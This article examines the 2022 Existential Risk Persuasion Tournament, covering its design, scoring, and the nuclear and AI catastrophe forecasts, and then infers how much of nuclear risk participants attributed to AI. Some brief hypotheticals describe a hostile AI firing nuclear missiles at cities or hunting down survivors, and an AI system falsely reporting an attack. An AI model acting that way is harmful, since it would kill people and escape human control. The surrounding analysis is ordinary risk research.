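# The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament on nuclear catastrophe and AI

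## How the 2022 tournament came about and how it worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting exercise that ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants estimated the chance that nuclear weapons, artificial intelligence (AI), engineered pathogens and other causes would kill a large part of humanity, or all of it, by 2100. They then argued over their estimates in teams and revised them. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), run by the economist Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, organised the tournament. Eighty-nine participants were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-run forecasting questions, and 80 were experts, most of them specialists in one of the risks. *Forecasting existential risks* (2023), with Karger as first author, reports the full results. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues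 later published a peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025).

The participants judged nuclear risk and AI risk under separate headings. Nobody asked them how much of the nuclear risk would come from AI, so readers have to infer that figure from the participants' other answers. The inference depends on who the participants were, exactly what the questions counted, and what reason the participants had to report what they believed.

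### Forecasting without feedback

The XPT grew out of research on forecasting much nearer events. In a forecasting tournament, organisers pose questions that will have a clear answer by a fixed date, collect probabilities, and score each forecaster once that date has passed. In the early 2010s IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran such a tournament on geopolitics, with questions on topics such as leadership turnover in Russia and Zimbabwe. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped lead, won it. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), the project's best method of pooling forecasts was on the right side of 50/50 for 86.2% of daily forecasts, and it beat the simple average of a control group of untrained people working alone by 60%. The project moved the top 2% of its first-year forecasters into elite teams, and they were the original superforecasters.

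Superforecasters' track record covers questions that resolve within a year or two. Questions about 2100 differ most obviously in that no score will arrive in time to teach forecasters anything or reward them for being right. Human extinction also has no precedents to count, unlike death by lightning, whose probability can be estimated from last year's deaths. The probabilities are small too, and Karger, in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, pointed out that most of the evidence on good forecasting comes from questions where the true answer lies between 20% and 80%.

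Small probabilities are hard to score usefully even when a question does resolve. The Brier rule, a common way to score forecasts, in its simplest form squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If one forecaster gives an event 1%, another gives it 0.1%, and it does not happen, their penalties are 0.0001 and 0.000001. The penalties barely differ, even though a tenfold disagreement about the chance of a catastrophe is enormous. Critics had made a related complaint that tournaments in general reward rigour on near-term trivia and teach people to neglect rare disasters. Tetlock took up that complaint in a talk and presented "hybrid persuasion-forecasting" tournaments as part of the answer, according to the SAGE Center's abstract, *Forty Years of Forecasting Tournaments*.

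Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock set out the plan for such a tournament in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a technical report dated 18 March 2022. They list ten challenges, including how to write questions that are both checkable and relevant, how to mix generalists with specialists, and how to get people to distinguish honestly between probabilities below 1%. They propose two kinds of measure. The first uses short-run questions about early warning signs, which can be checked against events within a few years. The second, which they call intersubjective metrics, measures how well a forecaster predicts other forecasters' judgments. They call the first a gold standard and the second silver, and they want readers to trust the silver standard only where it demonstrably reduces noise or bias or predicts real outcomes.

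In their plan, Karger and colleagues did not expect anyone to see far ahead. They thought the useful people would be short-range forecasters who update quickly, and they justified the project on the assumption that any gain in foresight might extend no more than one to five years. The XPT's best-known forecasts, however, are for 2100. The plan's opening example is a great-power war in the 2030s, fought with biological and nuclear weapons and amplified by automated weapons systems, that kills at least 600 million people. The designers evidently had in mind disasters with several causes at once, but the tournament asked about causes one at a time.

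### Estimates made before 2022

Karger and Tetlock had applied for the grant in the summer of 2021. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that two events had prompted them to do so. The philosopher Toby Ord had published *The Precipice*, which included a table of his personal estimates of the risks to humanity, and the COVID-19 pandemic had made one of those risks vivid. Karger and Tetlock found no systematic survey of experts across several risks, only Ord's table, some think-tank reports, and a conference survey that people had filled out in a hurry.

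FRI listed a few earlier estimates beneath the nuclear catastrophe question for participants to read. The oldest came from the 2008 Global Catastrophic Risks Survey, which Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom conducted at a conference in Oxford. The others were Ord's, a set from an article by Benjamin Todd for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and one from a 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong.

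| Estimate | Outcome | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey | All nuclear wars kill 1 million people | 2100 | 30% |
| 2008 survey | All nuclear wars kill 1 billion people | 2100 | 10% |
| 2008 survey | Nuclear wars cause human extinction | 2100 | 1% |
| 2008 survey | Nuclear terrorism kills 1 billion people | 2100 | 1% |
| 2008 survey | Nuclear terrorism causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.03% |
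| Todd | Nuclear war kills 1 billion people | 2117 | 10% |
| Todd | Nuclear war ends human civilisation | 2117 | 1% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from nuclear war | 2120 | 0.1% |
| Pamlin and Armstrong | "Infinite impact" from nuclear war | 2115 | 0.005% |

The estimates for the worst outcome range from 1% down to 0.005%, a factor of 200. The spread reflects disagreement about the risk, since the differences in definition should, if anything, push the estimates the other way. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's long-term potential, which includes both extinction and a collapse without recovery. Pamlin and Armstrong's "infinite impact" covers either the end of all human life or a collapse of civilisation into great suffering with no recovery. Both categories are broader than extinction, so their probabilities should be higher than the 2008 survey's 1%, but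 Ord's is ten times lower and Pamlin and Armstrong's is 200 times lower.

Not all the estimates in this list are independent. Todd's figures, including the two for terrorism, match those of the 2008 survey, and he presumably took them from there. When the Forecasting Research Institute later compared its nuclear results with earlier work, it added a 2021 extrapolation by Michael Aird, which widened the range further. Aird estimated the nuclear contribution to existential risk by 2100 at 1.58%.

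It is unclear how reading this list affected the participants. A figure of 10% for a billion deaths may give forecasters a sensible starting point, or it may pull them towards an informal estimate made by conference attendees in 2008. Karger said in 2024 that FRI was still planning experiments on whether such reference points improve low-probability forecasts or merely anchor them.

### What the questions counted

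FRI's team spent about six months on definitions because they had found earlier writers using "AI risk" for anything from public annoyance to human extinction. The XPT used two thresholds for every major risk: catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of living humans within five years, and extinction, meaning the end of humanity or a fall in its population below 5,000. Participants gave a probability of each by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

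Close to eight billion people were alive in 2022, so 10% of the population is almost 800 million deaths. The earlier estimate with the closest threshold is the 2008 survey's 10% chance of a billion deaths. The tournament's threshold is so high that the war Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock imagined in their plan, with about ten times the deaths of the Second World War, could fall short of it.

The nuclear questions counted deaths from the blasts and from nuclear winter, the global cooling that soot from burning cities might cause. FRI asked about "incidents involving nuclear weapons" rather than "nuclear war" so that terrorist use would count too. It excluded accidents at nuclear power plants, dirty bombs and weapons tests, which its experts did not think could plausibly kill on this scale. If reasonable people disagreed about whether a catastrophe had occurred, a panel of experts would decide.

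All participants had to answer the questions about catastrophe and extinction. Each also received a random subset of 45 shorter-run questions, and could answer more. Some of these were about nuclear weapons, such as how many warheads there would be in the world or whether a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2024 or 2030. Because participants were spread over so many questions, some questions received very few answers. Four nuclear experts answered the one about 1,000 deaths, and only one answered the one about warheads.

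### Who took part

The organisers first advertised the project as the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament. They asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. They wrote to academic departments, companies, think tanks and organisations that work on existential risk, asked professional contacts to pass the invitation on, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. About 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements.

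The 80 experts whom they chose comprised 32 in AI, 15 who worked on existential risk as a whole, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate. FRI wanted the specialists roughly in proportion to the number of questions on each subject, and it had more questions about AI. For any given question FRI then separates domain experts, whose expertise is in the risk at issue, from non-domain experts, who know another risk, and from general x-risk experts, who study existential risk as a whole. An AI researcher is thus a domain expert on one page of the results and a non-domain expert on the next. (FRI's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* has the two main groups the wrong way round, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The breakdown of the experts adds up to 80, and 88 superforecasters answered the nuclear catastrophe question, so the figures of 89 and 80 must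 be right.)

There were about a dozen nuclear specialists. Karger called the experts a convenience sample and did not claim that they represented experts in general. They were people who wanted to spend four months on the tournament. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about existential risk, particularly from AI, is common in that movement. This gives some reason to suspect that the sample leans towards experts who worry about these risks, though some may well have gone to a meetup because of what they had already concluded from the evidence.

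Some participants dropped out, and a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* cited rates of 19% for the superforecasters and 51% for the experts. If those rates are right, far fewer than 80 experts took part in the later discussions.

FRI also recruited members of the public online and surveyed them on some of the questions. About 480 of them answered the nuclear ones. They took no part in the debate, so their answers show what people think before debating the questions.

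### The four stages

Each participant first gave probabilities without seeing anyone else's and explained them in writing. These initial forecasts are the baseline for judging whether the debate changed participants' views.

The organisers then put superforecasters and experts into separate teams. Expert teams mixed fields, so a nuclear specialist might argue with a virologist and a machine-learning researcher. Team members compared forecasts and reasons and revised their individual forecasts, but they didn't have to agree.

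The organisers then merged the teams to bring superforecasters and experts together, which was the purpose of the tournament. Members of each merged team read one another's arguments and updated their forecasts again. Each team also wrote a shared summary of its members' arguments, which FRI calls a rationale. In the last stage, members read other teams' forecasts and made final changes to their own. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022.

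Most of the tournament took place in writing, and Karger estimates that participants wrote more than five million words. Several of them described the work in comments under FRI's announcement. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics, often waited more than a week for a reply, and knew his teammates as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another had kept wishing for calls to discuss disagreements in depth. The organisers obtained a full record of the arguments participants wrote down, but it omits any that persuaded someone and were never written down.

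### Payment and reciprocal scoring

FRI set aside part of its grant to pay bonuses on the short-run questions when they resolved, in 2024 and 2030. It used a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. This approach didn't work for the 2100 questions because, as Karger remarked, it is very hard to make anyone care about $10 that depends on events so far off.

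The tournament could not wait until 2100 to score its long-range forecasts, so it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. In an invented example, five superforecasters put the chance of some catastrophe by 2100 at 1%, 2%, 3%, 6% and 20%. Their median, the middle answer, is 3%. Another participant, who cannot see these answers, has to predict that median, and her penalty is the square of her error. If she predicts 4%, the penalty is (0.04 − 0.03)² = 0.0001. If she predicts 13%, it is (0.13 − 0.03)² = 0.01, a hundred times as large. The organisers can calculate the penalty as soon as the answers are in.

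Karger and colleagues use game theory to explain why guessing other people's opinions could produce accurate forecasts. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only her own. A guessing game has bad equilibria: if all the players agree to answer 50%, everyone predicts everyone else perfectly, but the answers are worthless. The remedy is to choose forecasters with a record of accuracy, assign them at random to separate teams, and have each team predict the other's median. The players cannot collude, and each knows that the others are careful people with access to the same evidence, so her best guess at what they will conclude is her own best reading of that evidence.

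There is some experimental support for rewarding people for predicting other people's forecasts. Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris a test with 1,500 members of the public on short-run questions whose answers later became known. Five hundred of them gave their opinion without pay, 500 earned money for accuracy against the actual outcome, and 500 earned it for predicting what a group of superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the unpaid group. It matters whom people are predicting, because someone asked to guess what a random passer-by in New York thinks about a difficult question may do best by answering 50%.

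Applying the test to 2100 requires a further assumption, that the superforecasters' median is also a decent stand-in for the truth on long-run questions. Superforecasters have shown that they are good at short-run questions, but nobody has shown the same for events 80 years away. The scheme also does not reward a participant for knowing something the others have missed. If she believes the probability is 13% but expects the superforecasters to settle on 3%, she earns more by answering 3%.

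For each long-run risk question, the XPT asked participants for their own belief, a prediction of what the superforecasters would say, and a prediction of what the domain experts would say. Only the two predictions could earn a bonus. A participant who disagreed with a group could therefore give 13% as her own belief and 3% as her prediction of the group's answer. FRI's headline figures come from participants' own beliefs, so nobody earned a bonus for the accuracy of the XPT's probabilities for 2100. Earlier surveys of existential risk had also collected opinions without rewarding accuracy.

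FRI tried out separate bonuses for participants who both wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted other people's forecasts. A prize for persuasion alone would have gone to the best advocate, regardless of whether she was right, and the organisers wanted to reward people who moved others in the right direction. No one can yet check which direction is right on a question about 2100, so they used skill at predicting other participants' forecasts as a proxy.

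### Medians

FRI reports each group's forecast as the median of its members' final answers. With groups this small and probabilities this low, the median and the mean can differ greatly. If twelve of thirteen nuclear experts put extinction by 2100 at 0.5% and the thirteenth put it at 30%, the mean would be about 2.8%, but the median would be 0.5%. One eccentric answer or typing error therefore can't change the median much. But the median would also be the same if the thirteenth expert had said 1% or 90%, so a reader who sees only the group's figure can't tell whether a minority thought the risk was much higher.

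## The nuclear and AI forecasts of October 2022

By the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, and the median nuclear expert put it at 8%. For an AI catastrophe, the superforecasters' median was 2.13% and the AI experts' was 12%. The median forecasts for extinction were much lower than those for catastrophe, whatever the cause.

The table below gives the median forecasts from the final stage, after the debate and shortly before the release of ChatGPT. The nuclear figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) summary of its nuclear results. The AI figures come from an overview by Rose Hadshar and FRI staff, which covers only superforecasters and AI experts. N is the number of people who answered.

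| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% | 88 |
| | Domain experts (nuclear) | 1% | 3.4% | 8% | 13 |
| | Non-domain experts | 1.4% | 4% | 8% | 45 |
| | General x-risk experts | 1% | 3.08% | 7.24% | 15 |
| | Public survey | 4% | 6% | 10% | 478 |
| Nuclear extinction | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% | 88 |
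| | Domain experts (nuclear) | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% | 13 |
| | Non-domain experts | 0.01% | 0.071% | 0.19% | 44 |
| | General x-risk experts | 0.03% | 0.17% | 0.7% | 14 |
| | Public survey | 1% | 1% | 2% | 478 |
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 88 |
| | Domain experts (AI) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 30 |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 88 |
| | Domain experts (AI) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 29 |

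Thirteen people answered as nuclear experts, although FRI's breakdown of its recruits lists only 12. Presumably FRI counted someone from another category as a nuclear expert.

### The size of the disagreement

The nuclear experts' median forecast for nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was twice the superforecasters', but their median for nuclear extinction was more than seven times as high. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups may have disagreed more about the effects of nuclear winter than about the chance of a nuclear conflict.

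On AI, the experts' median was between five and six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about eight times for extinction. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced the results, it described the two groups as furthest apart on AI and most similar on nuclear war, based on differences in percentage points. By that measure, the gap on AI extinction was 2.62 points, more than five times the gap on nuclear extinction. As ratios, the two extinction gaps were almost the same size. The ratio seems the better measure for probabilities this small, because someone who moves from 0.074% to 0.55% should expect seven times as much harm, even though the change is less than half a percentage point. On catastrophe, the groups were further apart about AI by either measure.

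Knowledge of nuclear weapons can't explain much of the disagreement about nuclear catastrophe. Experts in other fields gave the same 8% median as the nuclear experts, and the general x-risk experts gave 7.24%. The superforecasters' median was about half that of each expert group. The expert groups differed more on nuclear extinction. Experts in other fields gave 0.19%, about a third of the nuclear experts' figure, and the general x-risk experts gave 0.7%, the highest of any group.

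The public gave higher figures still, but they deserve little weight. When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their median estimate of extinction from all causes by 2100 fell by six orders of magnitude, from 5% to 1 in 30 million. The odds version also included examples of very unlikely events, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from the format and how much from the examples. An FRI employee expected tournament participants to be less susceptible, because most experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could considerably change an estimate of 0.074%.

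### Which risk ranked higher

The superforecasters considered nuclear weapons the likelier cause of a catastrophe at all three dates. Their nuclear median was 50 times their AI median for 2030, two and a half times for 2050, and a little under twice for 2100. The lead shrinks because they thought AI harmless in the near term and increasingly dangerous later. For extinction, they put nuclear weapons ahead by a factor of ten for 2030, but by 2050 AI was ahead by a factor of three, and by 2100 by a factor of five. (Hadshar calls AI's lead "roughly an order of magnitude" at both later dates, which is generous.)

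The ranking changes with severity because the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe would very rarely cause human extinction. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median gives a rough estimate of how often a catastrophe would end in extinction. The estimate is rough because the median participant may differ between the two questions. For 2100, the superforecasters' ratio is about 1 in 54 for nuclear weapons and 1 in 6 for AI, while the domain experts' ratios are about 1 in 15 and 1 in 4. Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament*, a blog post about the results, suggests that a nuclear catastrophe is less likely to end in extinction because people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive the blasts and probably the nuclear winter, whereas an AI might deliberately hunt down survivors.

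The 2008 survey at the Oxford conference had produced the same reversal. Respondents gave superintelligent AI a 5% chance of killing a billion people by 2100 and a 5% chance of causing extinction, compared with 10% and 1% for nuclear war. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10% from AI and 0.1% from nuclear war. His ratio between these two risks is 100 to 1 and the superforecasters' is about 5 to 1, although Hadshar writes that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between risks, if not on their size.

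FRI also asked about the total risk from all causes. The superforecasters' median for any catastrophe by 2100 was 9.05%, and nuclear weapons, at 4%, were the largest single source they considered. The nuclear figure for 2030, 0.5%, was more than half of the 0.85% total. Their total for extinction by 2100 was 1%, about twice the sum of their medians for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural causes. They may have had other causes in mind, but medians from separate questions need not add up, so the totals don't show exactly what share the superforecasters gave to each risk. The median domain expert's totals by 2100 were 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction.

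The domain experts' median forecasts for 2100 were higher for AI than for nuclear weapons, at 12% versus 8% for catastrophe and 3% versus 0.55% for extinction. For 2030, the median for catastrophe was higher for nuclear weapons (1%) than for AI (0.35%), and the median for extinction was 0.02% for both.

These comparisons are much weaker than they look, because different experts gave the AI and nuclear figures. If every specialist thought their own subject the most dangerous, the experts' medians would show only which kind of specialist worried more. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that participants who gave higher estimates for AI tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and biological risks. A group's median therefore partly reflects its members' general pessimism, which alone could make the AI experts' median higher than the nuclear experts'. The superforecasters'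 ranking doesn't have this problem, since the same 88 people, or nearly the same, answered all four questions.

The non-domain experts' nuclear forecasts give some idea of what AI specialists thought about nuclear weapons. FRI recruited only 21 specialists in biology and climate, so at least 24 of the 45 non-domain experts who answered the nuclear catastrophe question must have worked on AI. The group's median forecasts were 8% for nuclear catastrophe by 2100 and 0.19% for nuclear extinction. If the AI specialists were typical of the group, they thought AI was modestly more likely than nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe and about 16 times as likely to cause extinction. The median could hide a difference between the AI specialists and the rest of the group, but it makes it less likely that the higher extinction forecast for AI is only the result of different people forecasting the two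 risks.

Hadshar gives AI medians only for superforecasters and AI experts, so those figures don't show whether the nuclear experts also ranked AI first.

The ranking also depends on which AI experts are counted. Hadshar reports separate medians for the fifth of each group who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts. The five AI experts in that top fifth gave medians of 3% for AI catastrophe by 2100 and 0.24% for AI extinction, both well below the nuclear experts' figures for nuclear weapons. The 16 superforecasters in their group's top fifth gave medians of 1.82% and 0.088%.

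Participants who were good at predicting other people's views gave lower estimates for every risk. A fair comparison would therefore need the nuclear forecasts of the nuclear experts who were best at this, perhaps two or three people, so the results don't show that the best-informed participants ranked nuclear weapons first. Familiarity may also have raised some participants' scores. Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who form a fairly small community and have often discussed forecasts with one another.

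### The range of answers within each group

FRI published the individual forecasts, which varied widely. The highest superforecaster estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. Apart from two outliers, the AI experts' answers were spread fairly evenly from 1 in 1,000 to near certainty, so few of them may have believed anything close to their median of 3%. For 2030, their answers spanned about ten orders of magnitude.

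Participants agreed somewhat more about nuclear weapons. Most superforecasters' estimates of nuclear extinction by 2100 were within a few orders of magnitude of 1 in 1,000, although one was 1 in a trillion. The nuclear experts' answers also varied over a few orders of magnitude, and there were so few experts that one or two changing their minds could have moved the median noticeably. The difference between their median of 0.55% and the general x-risk experts' 0.7% is therefore not very informative.

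Some participants gave certain outcomes a probability of exactly zero. They may have thought the outcomes were impossible, or rounded down a very small number. A median handles a zero the same way as a tiny positive number, but an average of the orders of magnitude cannot include a zero, because zero has no order of magnitude.

### Nuclear forecasts for the shorter run

The table below gives each group's median forecasts for three of the tournament's shorter-run nuclear questions, in order of date. The numbers in brackets show how many people answered. The first question counts only deaths in a single event.

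| Group | Weapon kills over 1,000, by 2024 and 2030 | Warheads in 2024, 2030 and 2040 | Nuclear-armed states in 2024, 2030 and 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1.5%, 4% (37) | 12,700; 12,900; 13,500 (31) | 9, 10, 11 (36) |
| Nuclear experts | 2%, 4.5% (4) | 9,949; 10,390; 11,990 (1) | 9, 10, 10 (3) |
| Non-domain experts | 2.1%, 6% (12) | 12,160; 12,084.5; 12,952.5 (10) | 9, 9, 11 (13) |
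| General x-risk experts | 3.3%, 9% (5) | 12,500; 11,500; 10,200 (5) | 9, 9.83, 12 (4) |
| Public survey | 2%, 7% (480) | not reported | 9, 10, 12 (480) |

The superforecasters gave a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030, eight times the chance they gave a nuclear catastrophe by then. They evidently thought that most uses of nuclear weapons would kill far fewer than 800 million people, the threshold for a catastrophe. The four nuclear experts who answered gave almost the same figure, 4.5%. This fits the suggestion that the two groups disagreed mainly about what would follow a nuclear attack, but four answers are weak evidence.

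The Forecasting Research Institute concludes from the short-run questions that superforecasters expected more proliferation and less nuclear conflict, while experts expected the opposite. It warns that the expert samples were small, and this warning probably deserves more weight than the conclusion. The nuclear experts' lower warhead forecast comes from one person, whose figure for 2024 was already about 2,750 below the superforecasters'. That would be a lot of disarmament in two years, so the expert may have counted a different set of warheads. The three nuclear experts and the superforecasters both forecast nine nuclear-armed states in 2024 and ten in 2030, and their forecasts for 2050 differed by one. The general x-risk experts expected the warhead total to fall while the number of nuclear-armed states rose to 12, which is hard to classify as either more or less proliferation.

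Participants also forecast which country would be first to use a nuclear weapon by 2030 against another nuclear power or an ally of one. FRI asked about this kind of attack because it could start a large nuclear war.

| First user | Superforecasters (33) | Nuclear experts (4–5) | Non-domain experts (10) | General x-risk experts (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1% | 1.87% | 2.13% | 3.8% |
| North Korea | 0.35% | 0.89% | 0.75% | 0.2% |
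| India | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.15% | 0.065% |
| Pakistan | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.25% | 0.092% |
| China | 0.15% | 0.2% | 0.27% | 0.78% |
| United States | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.76% | 0.6% |
| Israel | 0.1% | 0.043% | 0.1% | 0.044% |
| United Kingdom | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| France | 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Another state | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0% |
| A non-state actor | 0.02% | 0.000005% | 0.069% | 0.01% |
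| Nobody | 97.3% | 93.39% | 93.87% | 95.2% |

Every group thought that there would most likely be no such attack, and that Russia was the most likely to carry one out. The nuclear experts gave India and Pakistan a combined 1.5%, compared with 0.4% from the superforecasters. The groups thought an attack by non-state actors was very unlikely, and the nuclear experts put the chance at 1 in 20 million. The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median.

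The answers to the two questions about nuclear use show how unreliable the smallest samples are. The superforecasters gave a 2.7% chance that someone would attack a nuclear power or its ally by 2030 and a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people anywhere, which are compatible. The nuclear experts gave about 6.6% and 4.5%. It would be odd to expect about a third of attacks on a nuclear power or its ally to kill fewer than 1,000 people, though some could, for example at sea. More likely, the few experts who answered each question were not quite the same group, or someone answered carelessly.

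### How participants would divide money and researchers

FRI asked all participants how they would divide resources among the risks, in surveys before and after the tournament. They had to allocate an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk, the time of 100 new researchers who could work effectively in many fields, and $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes.

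Hadshar reports that AI received the largest share in almost every case. Two groups each answered three questions in two surveys, making twelve allocations, and AI came first in eleven. The exception was the superforecasters' division of the $50 billion in the survey after the tournament, in which nuclear risk came first and AI second. In both surveys, both groups also gave AI a smaller percentage share on this question than on the other two.

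The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, yet they would send the extra $10,000 and the extra researchers to AI. The value of an extra dollar depends on what people have already spent, so someone who thinks nuclear weapons more dangerous can still prefer to fund AI safety if it seems neglected. That reason doesn't apply to the $50 billion question, which assumes that all the existing spending is gone. Hadshar's possible explanation is that superforecasters see AI as underfunded at present but believe that nuclear risk should receive more in total.

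The explanation fits the survey after the tournament better than the one before it, in which the superforecasters put AI first even for the $50 billion. They may have come to take nuclear risk more seriously during the tournament, or AI less so. The two surveys may also have had different respondents. Some superforecasters may have cared more about extinction than about catastrophe, in which case putting AI first would agree with their own forecasts.

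The experts put AI first in all six of their allocations, including both divisions of the $50 billion. But these results combine answers from experts in all fields, and AI specialists outnumbered nuclear specialists by more than two to one. A group with the proportions reversed might have divided the money quite differently.

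## What the 2022 answers imply about AI's share of nuclear risk

AI's share of nuclear risk is the fraction of the probability of nuclear catastrophe that would be absent without advanced AI. The tournament did not ask participants to estimate this share, and a nuclear war started by an AI system could count as both a nuclear and an AI catastrophe. How much the answers reveal about the share depends on how large that overlap could be. If participants counted such wars as both, the superforecasters' medians limit the overlap to at most about half of the nuclear risk by 2100. The experts' medians set no such limit, and neither group's answers rule out a share close to zero.

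### Disasters with two causes

FRI's rules for the nuclear catastrophe question counted deaths if nuclear weapons were their direct or proximate cause. The weapons were a proximate cause if the disaster would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, without their substantial involvement in the year before it. To apply this but-for test, FRI suggested imagining that the weapons had unexpectedly failed to work. If the disaster would have been about as likely anyway, the weapons did not count as its cause.

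This test does not depend on who or what launched the weapons. Suppose an AI system falsely reports an incoming attack, a government retaliates, and the war and nuclear winter that follow kill a billion people. If the warheads had failed, nearly all of those people would have lived, so this counts as a nuclear catastrophe even if everyone agrees that the AI system was to blame.

But some AI disasters in which nuclear weapons go off would fail the test. A hostile AI system might fire nuclear missiles at cities while holding an engineered pathogen in reserve. The deaths would then have been likely even without the missiles, so nuclear weapons would not have caused them in FRI's sense. A more capable AI system would have more alternatives, so its use of nuclear weapons would count as a nuclear catastrophe less often.

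The false-alarm war could also count as an AI catastrophe, depending on what it means for AI to cause a death. Hadshar quotes the AI extinction question as whether AI "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". That wording doesn't specify what counts as causing. The war counts under a but-for test like the nuclear one, because it would not have happened without the faulty system, but not under a stricter rule that requires AI to do the killing itself.

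How participants read the question matters more for working out what they believed than how a panel might one day rule on it. At least three teams discussed nuclear war triggered by AI in their written summaries for the AI catastrophe question, so some participants evidently thought such a war counted as an AI catastrophe, though it is unclear how many.

### The largest share the answers allow

If participants counted nuclear wars started by AI as both nuclear and AI catastrophes, such wars can't be more probable than AI catastrophes overall. The superforecasters' median probability was 2.13% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 4% for a nuclear one. Wars started by AI could therefore account for at most 53% of the nuclear risk (2.13 / 4).

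The experts' median forecasts were 12% for an AI catastrophe and 8% for a nuclear catastrophe. Because the AI figure is higher, every nuclear catastrophe could also be an AI catastrophe, so the ceiling on AI's share of nuclear risk is 100%. The same calculation gives these ceilings for the other dates and for extinction.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 2% | 40% | 53% |
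| | Domain experts | 35% | no limit | no limit |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 10% | no limit | no limit |
| | Domain experts | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The 2% ceiling for 2030 is the most informative figure here. The superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe by 2030 was so unlikely that nearly all the nuclear risk they saw before then must have come from causes other than AI.

The ceiling holds only if participants followed the rules on both questions. Some may have counted AI-started wars only under AI because they took the nuclear question to be about ordinary wars. The superforecasters' full nuclear risk would then be their 4% plus the risk from the wars they left out, and AI's share could be at most 2.13 out of 6.13, or 35%. If they instead counted those wars only under nuclear weapons, the AI forecast would not limit AI's share.

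AI could also contribute to a nuclear war without anyone calling the result an AI catastrophe. Suppose that over 20 years AI makes submarines much easier to find, and a government that no longer trusts its submarines to survive a first strike decides to strike first. The war would not have happened without AI, so it counts toward AI's share of nuclear risk. A participant might still reasonably leave it out of the AI forecast, because people made every decision. If the superforecasters had many wars of this kind in mind, their view of AI's share could have been above 53%.

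### Whether the answers force any overlap

If a person's probabilities for separate causes of catastrophe add up to more than their probability for a catastrophe of any kind, they must believe that two of the causes could both occur, in one disaster or in separate ones. For example, a forecaster who gives 6% to AI, 6% to nuclear weapons and 10% to catastrophe of any kind must think there is at least a 2% chance that AI and nuclear weapons both cause one.

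The superforecasters' medians for the separate causes add up to less than their median for the total. Hadshar gives 2.13% for AI, 4% for nuclear weapons, 1.8% for pathogens and 0.05% for natural causes such as asteroids. These add up to 7.98%, while superforecasters gave 9.05% when FRI asked for the total directly. (The pathogen figure combines a 0.8% risk from engineered pathogens with a 1% risk from natural ones. It comes from the postmortem survey, which most participants answered once, after the tournament, because FRI's funders had worried that debating the question in the tournament would spread dangerous information.) The superforecasters could therefore have believed that AI and nuclear weapons would never cause a catastrophe together.

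The total also makes the largest overlaps a little harder to believe. If no AI catastrophe were also a nuclear one, causes that FRI did not ask about separately would account for 1.07 points. If every AI catastrophe were also a nuclear one, the listed causes would cover only 5.85 points, and other causes would have to account for 3.2, more than the superforecasters gave AI. That is possible, but it would be surprising if FRI had left out something so dangerous.

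The domain experts' 12% for AI and 8% for nuclear weapons add up to their 20% total, leaving nothing for pathogens or other causes. Anyone who held all these views would have to believe that some of the risks overlap, but the AI and nuclear figures came from different specialists, so perhaps nobody held them all.

### Trying out values for the overlap

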